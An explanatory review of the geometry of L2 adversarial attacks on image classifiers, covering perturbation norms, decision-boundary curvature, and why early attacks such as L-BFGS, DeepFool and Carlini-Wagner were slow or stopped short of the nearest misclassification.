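# Direction and norm in adversarial perturbations: the geometry of L2 attacks and defences on neural networks

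## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does its L2 norm measure?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. In the usual example, a faint pattern computed for a particular photograph and classifier is added to the pixels. The classifier labelled the original correctly but mislabels the altered version, while a person comparing the two may notice no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and produced one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one display, AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, labels a whole column of slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

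Random noise does much less harm than an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. These changes were about sixteen times smaller than the noise, but did far more damage because of the direction in which they moved the image.

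Any perturbation δ can be written as εu, where u is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction and ε is the length of δ. An attack can search for the direction and length together or handle them separately. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that handles them separately, called Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). Almost all experiments on this subject use image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial examples also occur in translation, audio classification and reinforcement learning. Results for images may not carry over to other domains. Text, for instance, consists of discrete symbols, so it can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps.

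### From picture to prediction

A neural network receives a picture as a list of numbers x, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. The network turns x into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the classes cat, dog and fox have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts "cat".

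Attacks need a measure of how right or wrong the network is. One choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41; if it shows a dog, the loss is about 1.41. The other choice is the logit margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. For the cat it is 2 − 1 = 1. The margin is negative exactly when the network gets the picture wrong, and it is zero on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network is tied between two classes. Cross-entropy has no fixed value at the boundary, because a probability of 0.4 for the true class can mean a right or wrong answer, depending on how the other classes share the remaining 0.6.

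The lecture slides *Adversarial Examples* (Pardo, 2020) describe training a network as repeated small steps against the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, with the data held fixed. An attack instead holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A University of Oslo lecture (2021) describes an attack that starts from the picture and repeatedly adds a small multiple of the input gradient of the desired class's logit, until that class has the highest score. The attack works, but no step in it minimises the length of the change.

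Computing this gradient requires access to the network's architecture and learned weights, which the attacker has in the white-box setting that Rony and colleagues adopt. Real attackers often know less, and black-box attacks cover those cases. The argument for assuming full knowledge comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to neural network defences. A defence that survives white-box attack also survives black-box attack, but the converse does not hold.

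An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the perturbed input any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives it a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Every perturbation that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so for a given input, the shortest untargeted perturbation is never longer than the shortest targeted one.

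### Measuring the change

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary Euclidean length: square every coordinate, add the squares, take the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0),

‖δ‖₂ = √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.5 and ‖δ‖∞ = 0.4.

Dividing δ by its L2 norm gives its direction, u = (0.6, −0.8, 0).

The two norms nearly agree on a vector this short, but they can differ greatly on an image. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1 in both cases, while changing all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

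The same L2 norm therefore means different things for pictures of different sizes. Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures of vehicles and animals, and ImageNet contains larger photographs. Researchers crop and resize the ImageNet photographs to suit the network; Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Rony and colleagues attacked, takes 299 × 299 inputs. An ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255, and the last column shows the L2 norm of changing every value by one step.

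| Dataset | Classes | Input size | Numbers per input | L2 norm of one step everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28 × 1 | 784 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 1,000 | 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | 2.03 |

Rony and colleagues found a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.7 that changes the label of one ImageNet photograph from "curly-coated retriever" to "microwave". The root-mean-square change across the image's 268,203 numbers is about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

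Papers report the size of perturbations in different units, so their figures can't always be compared directly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, as does most later work on these attacks. Some papers keep the range 0 to 255, which makes every norm 255 times larger. Szegedy and colleagues reported root-mean-square distortion, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Their average of 0.065 for one small MNIST network corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.8.

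The perturbed image x + δ must still be a valid image, so every coordinate must lie between 0 and 1. A pixel that is already black, for example, cannot get darker. This constraint confines x + δ to a box, and the most direct way to satisfy it is to clip x + δ by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping changes both the length and the direction of δ.

### Two problems an attack can solve

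Write d for the number of input values, y for the true label, Z for the logits and J for the cross-entropy loss. A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest mistake:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to argmaxₖ Zₖ(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version of this problem in 2013, with the requirement that the network output one chosen label. A fixed-budget attack sets a length ε in advance and looks for the worst loss within it:

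maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Rony and colleagues explain that the fixed-budget problem is easier to handle because both of its constraints concern only δ. If a step leaves the permitted region, projection moves δ to the nearest permitted point. The minimum-norm problem constrains the network's prediction, and nobody has a formula for the nearest point at which a deep network's prediction changes.

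The two problems also differ slightly because the point with the highest cross-entropy in a given ball may be classified correctly while another point in the ball is misclassified. Suppose that at one point the true class has probability 0.40 and two rivals have 0.30 each, so the prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. At another point the true class has 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Minimising the logit margin instead of maximising the cross-entropy removes this discrepancy.

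A solution to the minimum-norm problem for every test input contains more information than a fixed-budget result. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation of norm at most ε. An input meets that condition exactly when its nearest mistake lies farther away than ε. Writing δ*(x) for the smallest successful perturbation of x, and giving it length 0 if the network gets the unaltered picture wrong, the robust accuracy is

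ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs with ‖δ*(x)‖₂ > ε.

Suppose five inputs have minimum distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Then ρ(0), the ordinary accuracy, is 80%, and ρ falls to 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.5, 20% at 0.9 and zero at 1.4. These five distances determine the whole robustness curve, the plot of robust accuracy against ε. For minimum-norm attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend computing the curve by sorting the distances and sweeping a threshold along them. A fixed-budget attack gives one point on the curve per run, though repeating it with a binary search over ε for each input can estimate the minimum distances.

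The whole curve matters because the curves of two networks can cross. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, ranks defended networks at a single value of ε. When *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked defended networks at other values, 17 defences moved by at least five places on CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm.

Real attacks only approximate δ*. The length of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest mistake, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Researchers have put much effort into attacks that find shorter perturbations because the curve alone cannot distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack.

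### Why L2, and the case against it

The L2 norm came into this field from image processing. Engineers compare a compressed picture with its original by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding values, which for a perturbation equals ‖δ‖₂²/d. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE in decibels, which for values between 0 and 1 is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE). Rony and colleagues give this link as their reason for using L2, but concede that the norm "does not perfectly capture perceptual similarity". Their retriever-to-microwave perturbation has a PSNR of about 57 decibels. The software firm Fora Soft gives 30 to 50 decibels as the normal range for compressed 8-bit video.

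Researchers also use the L2 norm for its geometry. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses it so that the step points in the direction of the gradient. Habit is another reason. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 highly cited ones that measured attacks by pixel p-norms, the family that includes L2 and L-infinity. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had.

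Image engineers had doubted the measure long before. In *Mean Squared Error* (2009), Wang and Bovik wrote of its "poor performance" as a visual metric. Wang's *Image Quality Assessment* shows five distorted versions of one picture with almost identical MSE (215 to 225, for pixel values from 0 to 255). Their scores on a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, range from 0.67 to 0.99. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight shift or rotation of a photograph is nearly invisible but produces a large L2 distance. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while the L2 distance stays small.

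Sen and colleagues tested whether L2 distance tracks human perception. Participants saw a picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation along one fixed direction until the picture looked just noticeably different. The researchers kept 42 of the 68 participants after excluding those who were inattentive. If L2 distance tracked perception, the stopping distance for a given picture should be the same in every direction. For the macaw, the median was about 1,049 along a direction taken from an adversarial attack, and about four times as large, 4,402, when every value moved by the same amount toward the middle of its range (roughly 4.1 and 17.3 on the 0-to-1 scale).

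Another comparison from the same experiment rules out all the other pixel norms as measures of how noticeable a change is. Changing 288 red values by the same strength gives the same norm, whichever norm one picks, whether the values are at random places in the cat picture or around the cat's eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at strength 62 and the one around the eyes at 37. How noticeable a change is therefore depends on its direction as well as its length, and a norm measures only length. Participants could go back to the original picture, which a real inspector may not have, so the thresholds could well be higher in practice, but that would hardly change this conclusion.

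A better measure is hard to find. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds perturbations by LPIPS, a learned distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on the two pictures, with weights fitted to human judgements. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that such metrics are also vulnerable to adversarial attack, since imperceptible perturbations can often overturn their judgements.

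Defenders of L2 mostly accept all this and argue that the test does not need a faithful model of human vision. Carlini and colleagues describe norm-bounded attacks as "highly limited" but well defined, and argue that a network that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. *RobustBench* likewise treats robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. This argument is sound provided ε is small enough that every picture within that distance of the original still shows the same thing. It doesn't matter how many harmless changes lie farther out.

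Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, thinks the discussion shouldn't be mainly about perception. He describes a norm ball as an easy way to extend a known label to nearby unlabelled pictures, in a "toy game" for basic research with little bearing on practical security. He still argues against L2, because L2 distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures share a label. Leaving out the 1s, the closest pair of MNIST digits with different labels is a 4 and a 9 at an L2 distance of 2.83, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 and leaves it plainly a 4. At the budget of 1.5 that Rony and colleagues use for MNIST, the balls around these two digits overlap, so no classifier can assign the correct label everywhere in both balls. Since this is the closest pair, the effect at 1.5 is probably small, but it grows with the budget.

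## Why does the gradient give the direction of the smallest L2 perturbation?

If a classifier's logit margin is a linear function of the input, the shortest adversarial perturbation has an exact formula and points directly against the margin's gradient. Deep networks are not linear, so the negative gradient at the original input only approximates the best direction. How good the approximation is depends on how far away the decision boundary is and how much it curves.

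### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes and margin m(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, b is a number and w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The gradient of this margin is w at every input. A perturbation δ changes the margin by exactly w·δ, so it brings a correctly classified x to the boundary when w·δ = −m(x). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the change that a perturbation of a given length can make:

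|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂,

with equality only when δ is parallel to w. Reaching the boundary therefore takes a length of at least m(x)/‖w‖₂, and exactly one perturbation manages it with that length:

δ* = −(m(x)/‖w‖₂²) w.

Suppose w = (3, 4) and the margin is 2. Then ‖w‖₂ = 5, the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away, and δ* = −(0.24, 0.32). The margin falls by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. This leaves the two classes tied, so an attack has to go slightly farther.

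Moving perpendicular to w makes the perturbation longer without bringing the input any closer to the boundary. For example, adding (0.4, −0.3) to δ* gives (0.16, −0.62), which also reaches the boundary but has length 0.64. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves that, in general, whether δ fools a linear classifier depends only on its component along w. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the distance bound for other norms, using Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy-Schwarz. Under those norms, the best direction generally differs from the gradient's.

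The formula does not include the limits on pixel values. If x = (0.1, 0.9), the first coordinate can fall by only 0.1, not 0.24. The second then has to fall by 0.425 to make up the difference, and the shortest valid perturbation has length 0.437.

With more than two classes, there is one boundary for each rival class. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives the first-order distance from x to the boundary between the true class y and a rival k as

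|Z_y(x) − Z_k(x)| / ‖∇Z_y(x) − ∇Z_k(x)‖₂,

and the nearest mistake is the smallest of these distances. It need not belong to the runner-up. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, dog is the closer rival by score. But if the gradient differences have lengths 2 for dog and 10 for fox, the dog boundary is 0.5 away and the fox boundary only 0.2.

The direction also depends on the choice of loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the sum of ∇Z_k − ∇Z_y over all classes k other than y, each weighted by the probability of class k. With two classes, this points exactly opposite to the gradient of the margin. With three or more, it combines the directions for several classes, so it need not point at the nearest boundary, even in a linear classifier.

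### Searching over directions

Writing δ = εu, with u of length 1, turns the minimum-norm problem into a search over directions. For each u, let ε(u) be the distance from x to the first mistake along the ray x + εu, or infinity if the ray never meets one. The smallest perturbation then has length

‖δ*‖₂ = the minimum of ε(u) over all unit vectors u.

Finding ε(u) for a given u is a one-dimensional problem. The hard part is choosing u, which has as many coordinates as the picture has numbers. For a linear margin, ε(u) is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between u and −w. For w = (3, 4) and margin 2, this gives:

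| Direction u | Angle from −w | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0° | 0.40 |
| (0, −1) | 37° | 0.50 |
| (−1, 0) | 53° | 0.67 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 90° | never reaches the boundary |

An error of 10 degrees in direction lengthens the required perturbation by about 1.5%, and an error of 60 degrees doubles it. The length rises steeply near a right angle, and at 89 degrees the perturbation must be 57 times as long. For nonlinear networks, *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the distance along a fixed direction u in the same form, as the logit difference divided by its rate of change along u, with an added remainder for the nonlinear part of each logit.

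In a high-dimensional space, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The vector's component along any fixed direction, such as the normal to the decision boundary, is therefore typically about 1/√d in size. A perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as one along the normal to get equally far towards a flat boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this factor is about 55. The median factor is higher, about 82, even if the attacker can go either way along each random line, because half of all random directions have a component smaller than 0.67/√d in absolute value.

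*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) formally relates adversarial and random perturbations for linear classifiers, and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtains the same √d scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network often still classifies digits correctly under noise far larger than the perturbations that fool it. The geometry explains this, because a classifier can tolerate a lot of noise even when every image lies very close to a boundary.

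### Testing the square-root rule

A compromise between a random direction and the best one is to find the shortest adversarial perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers this perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. If m is 1% of d, it is only about 10 times as long and may still be too small to see.

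They then tested the rule on four trained networks (one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet), using 1,000 samples per network and a new random subspace for each sample. They divided the measured ratio of lengths by √(d/m), so perfect agreement would give 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 across all networks and subspace sizes. The largest error was for the CIFAR-10 network at m = d/100, where perturbations were about 11 times as long as the unrestricted ones instead of the predicted 10. Both ImageNet networks were within 4% of the prediction at that subspace size.

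This is good evidence that the boundaries look nearly flat from most angles, but it does not cover the case of a single random direction. The smallest subspaces had about 31 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and many more for ImageNet. A single random ray has to travel dozens or hundreds of times the shortest distance to reach the boundary, so the boundary would need to stay flat over a much longer range. For one random direction on CIFAR-10, the theorem for curved boundaries requires a radius of curvature at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues supported their flatness assumption with two-dimensional slices through the boundary, because the curvature in their theorem is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The boundary looked almost straight in these slices, except where the regions of three classes met.

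### Curved boundaries

Imagine a sphere around x that grows until it first touches the decision boundary. At the point of contact the sphere and a smooth boundary share a tangent plane. The radius δ* is perpendicular to the sphere, so it is perpendicular to the boundary too, and the gradient of the margin at that point is also perpendicular to the boundary. Hence

δ* = −λ ∇m(x + δ*) for some λ > 0.

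If δ* were not parallel to this gradient, we could shorten it by moving its endpoint along the boundary. When some pixels are already at 0 or 1, δ* has to be parallel to the gradient only on the pixels whose values can still both increase and decrease.

The gradient in this tangency condition is the one at x + δ*, the point the attack is meant to find. An attack starts with the gradient at x, which may point in a different direction. For example, if x is the origin of a plane and the margin is m(a, b) = 1 − a − b², ignoring pixel limits, then the gradient at x is (−1, 0). The margin therefore falls fastest in the positive a direction, which reaches the boundary at (1, 0), a distance of 1. But the nearest boundary points are (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71), at a distance of 0.87. Each lies about 55 degrees from the positive a direction.

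The point (1, 0) also satisfies the tangency condition, since the gradient there is again (−1, 0). It is not the nearest boundary point, because the boundary curves around x more tightly than the sphere does, with a radius of curvature of 0.5 at (1, 0) against the sphere's radius of 1. The tangency condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, state that where the boundary bends towards the picture at its nearest point, the radius of curvature must exceed the distance between them.

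Even a point that passes this second test may be only a local minimum. If x moves to (0, 0.1) in the same example, the nearest point on the upper branch of the boundary is 0.78 away and the nearest on the lower branch is 0.95 away. An attack that reaches the lower point can't shorten its perturbation by changing direction slightly. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) notes that the minimum-norm problem for a deep network may have several local minima, and its attack aims for a good one.

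The gradient gives the direction of the smallest perturbation more accurately as the input approaches the boundary. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) cites a theorem that for any angle, however small, there is a distance from the boundary within which the gradient at x differs by less than that angle from the gradient at the nearest boundary point. This is a reason to recompute the gradient as the input moves toward the boundary, though the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary images start close enough.

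### How much do real boundaries bend?

Researchers measure curvature at a boundary point by cutting the boundary with a plane that contains the normal at that point, then fitting a circle to the resulting curve there. The curvature is one divided by the circle's radius, and a straight line has curvature zero. A boundary in d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures, each measured along one of d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions in the boundary.

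*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) gave some reason to expect highly curved boundaries, because it found that in networks with random weights, some principal curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers. Trained networks turned out to have flatter boundaries in most directions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) computed the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary points they found for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, on two networks. The large majority were close to zero, and the rest had both signs, with a bias towards negative values.

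The boundary is flat along most directions, but adversarial perturbations have a large share of their length in the few directions where it tends to bend. The same researchers collected the most curved directions near 100 training pictures and combined them into a shared subspace of 200 dimensions. They then measured the fraction of a perturbation's length that remained after projection onto this subspace. The fraction was 0.25 for random noise, about what would be expected by chance for 200 dimensions out of 3,072. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other. Tests with random subspaces, like those of 2016, would mostly miss these curved directions.

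Paiton and colleagues examined more directions per picture. They took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, ten from each class, and searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled 100 random directions inside each resulting subspace. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. On the normally trained network, the perturbations became visible only after the fiftieth direction. A picture therefore has many fairly short ways across the boundary, and an attack that misses the best direction may still find one nearly as good. The distance probably grows somewhat faster than it did in their samples, because they counted only boundary points within the pixel limits. For the normally trained network, the directions they counted could be as few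 as 40% of those sampled.

They measured the boundary's curvature near 50 images and found both positive and negative curvature at every point. Curvature was notably larger in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones, which agrees with the 2017 result. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs, flattened the boundary. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

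Many image networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and its formula changes at their edges. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of a ReLU network's boundary is strictly either zero or undefined. Curvature values measured for these networks describe how a surface made of many flat pieces bends overall.

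### Where the linear approximation fails

The flat pieces also determine when the linear formula is exact. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) compares the distance from x to the edge of the polytope containing it with the distance from x to the boundary of the linear classifier that holds there. If the boundary is no farther than the edge, the linear formula gives the true smallest perturbation, ignoring pixel limits. Otherwise the ray leaves the polytope before it reaches the predicted boundary, and the predicted distance may be too large or too small.

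In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) used this piecewise structure to compute a small set of sensitive directions from the network's weights and the units active on a given picture, without computing an input gradient. On MNIST, removing the components along these directions from adversarial perturbations cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.42%. Training a network against these directions matched 40-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the picture's norm but fell behind for larger ones, as expected once perturbations leave the linear region. The experiments cover only MNIST, and Johnson and Rim make no claim about higher-resolution pictures.

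On larger networks, we can use the tangency condition to directly check how well linear steps work. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between a perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed picture. This cosine would be 1 at the true nearest point on the boundary. They tested *DeepFool* (2015), an attack that repeatedly steps to the boundary of a linear approximation, and their own attack, which adds a step to correct the direction.

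| CIFAR-10 network | Cosine, DeepFool | Cosine, corrected direction |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

Linear steps give nearly the right direction on the small network, but on the two deeper ones they end at points where the perturbation is roughly 80 degrees from the boundary's normal. This error makes the perturbations larger. On WRN-28-10, the median perturbation norm was 0.26 with DeepFool and 0.09 with the corrected direction, though part of that difference comes from DeepFool overshooting the boundary. Even with the corrected direction, the average cosine between the perturbation and the normal is 0.80, so at least some of these perturbations are probably not the shortest either.

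A rough calculation indicates how far from x the gradient at x stays accurate. For the fixed-budget problem, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, derive a condition much like tangency, in which the best perturbation δ of length ε points along the loss gradient at x + δ. One can look for this δ by repeatedly recomputing the gradient at the latest perturbed image and rescaling it to length ε. They show that this procedure converges if 2ε‖H‖/‖∇J(x)‖₂ is below 1, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes.

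Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the same kind of ratio, the norm of the Hessian divided by that of the gradient, and found an average of 74 for a normally trained network. This limits the guarantee to ε below about 0.007, less than a tenth of the median distance of 0.09 on WRN-28-10. For a network trained on DDN's adversarial examples, the ratio fell to 4.3, which raises the limit to about 0.12, still well below that network's median distance of 0.73. These figures are pessimistic, since the Hessian norm reflects only the most curved direction and the iteration can converge without the guarantee. They also combine an average ratio for the network's output with a condition on its loss. Still, the gap is wide enough that an attack on a normally trained network can't rely on the first gradient alone to reach the nearest boundary point.

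## Why did earlier L2 attacks take thousands of steps or stop short of the nearest point?

An attack that can't rely on its first gradient has to compute more, and how many depends mostly on how it handles the requirement that the network misclassify x + δ. Some attacks before 2018 turned this requirement into a weighted term in the function they minimised, and computed thousands of gradients to find the right weight. DeepFool replaced the network with a series of linear approximations. It needed only a few gradients, but often ended at a boundary point other than the nearest one.

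### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty method, which replaces a constraint with a weighted extra term in the function being minimised. For a target class t, they minimised

c‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The weight c sets how much length counts against the loss. If c is too large, the solution stays so close to x that it keeps its old label. Lowering c lets the solution reach the target class, but lowering it too far makes the solution go farther than it needs to. The best value is therefore the largest c that still produces the target label. (Their paper specifies the smallest, which would be right if the weight multiplied the loss instead of the length.) Finding the best c requires solving the whole problem again for each value tried.

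The attack is named after L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients. Szegedy and colleagues used a version that also accepts limits on each coordinate, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. They note that their method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the answer is approximate.

It was also slow. *DeepFool* timed it on a 2015 laptop at more than 4 seconds per digit for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds per picture for a larger CIFAR-10 network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that training networks on such examples was not practical at the time because this optimisation took too much computation.

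### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but moved the weight to the other term and replaced the loss. In its untargeted form, their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + C · max(0, m(x + δ)),

where m is the logit margin. The second term vanishes once the picture reaches the boundary, and from then on only the length matters. The targeted form uses the highest other logit minus the target's logit in place of m.

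Carlini and Wagner used logits because losses based on softmax probabilities can have gradients that change enormously during the attack. With two classes, the size of the cross-entropy gradient scales with the probability of the wrong class. That probability is one millionth when the network gives the right class 99.9999%, and one half at the boundary. A weight C large enough to move the picture at the start is therefore about 500,000 times larger than it needs to be at the boundary. They measured a similar range for one of their losses, whose average gradient rose from 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The target's logit, by contrast, changed almost linearly along the straight line between the two pictures, so a single C can work for the whole route.

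One experiment compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST attacks. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit difference always succeeded, and its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% longer (4.35). A loss based on the difference between softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

The logit loss also defeated defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the logits so large that the softmax probabilities usually rounded to exactly 0 or 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Their gradients rounded to zero, so L-BFGS and DeepFool had no direction to follow. The Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded on every picture, with an average perturbation norm of 1.7 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.36 on the ordinary one. Both averages use the easiest target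 class for each picture.

To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes the perturbed picture as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searches over w, which can take any value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner worried that clipping after each step would disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss has another problem, because a pixel pushed past its limit gets a zero gradient and can't find its way back. A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite w, so the implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) rescales the values slightly before converting them. In the end, the choice mattered little. With the logit loss and random targets, clipping after each step gave an average norm of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 with tanh.

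### Why the weight C is hard to set

Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ, and the margin starts at m and falls at a steady rate g. The boundary is at δ = m/g, and the attack minimises

δ² + C · max(0, m − gδ).

Before the boundary, the slope of this function is 2δ − Cg, which is zero at δ = Cg/2. If that point comes before m/g, the attack stops there and the picture keeps its label. The attack therefore reaches the boundary only if

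C ≥ 2m/g².

With m = 2 and g = 5, the boundary is at a distance of 0.4 and C must be at least 0.16. At C = 0.1, the attack would stop at 0.25, with a margin of 0.75 left. With m = 10 and g = 2, C must be at least 5, about 31 times as much. An attacker who knew m and g could calculate C directly, but in a deep network g changes as the input moves.

Choosing a very large C to be safe leaves the minimum at m/g but makes it hard to reach by gradient steps. In the earlier example, m = 2 and g = 5, so the minimum is at δ = 0.4. If δ starts at 0 and each step moves it downhill by 0.01 times the slope, then with C = 0.2 it reaches 0.4 after 80 steps and stays within 0.01 of it. With C = 20, the first step takes δ to 1.0, which is 2.5 times as far as it should go. Beyond the boundary only the length term acts, and it shrinks δ by 2% per step, so δ takes 46 steps to cross back. The next step takes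 it to 1.39, and the cycle repeats.

In one dimension this mostly wastes time, since an attack that saves its shortest success would still record 0.403. In a picture, which has thousands of dimensions, each big jump also moves the perturbation far along whatever direction the gradient had when the jump began. Carlini and Wagner describe these early steps as "overly-greedy", because they reduce the loss without accounting for the perturbation's length.

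Smaller steps reduce the jumps but slow everything else down. With C = 20, the steps must be 100 times smaller to match the jumps at C = 0.2. Only the length term removes any part of δ perpendicular to the margin's gradient. With plain gradient descent, halving this wasted part takes about 34 steps at the original step size and about 3,500 at the reduced size. Carlini and Wagner instead used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, and found that it converged much faster than plain gradient descent to solutions of the same quality. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, list slow convergence and poor conditioning as general weaknesses of penalty methods, and propose adjusting the weight during the attack.

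Carlini and Wagner tried values of C from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, while above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. They recommend the smallest C that works, which gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

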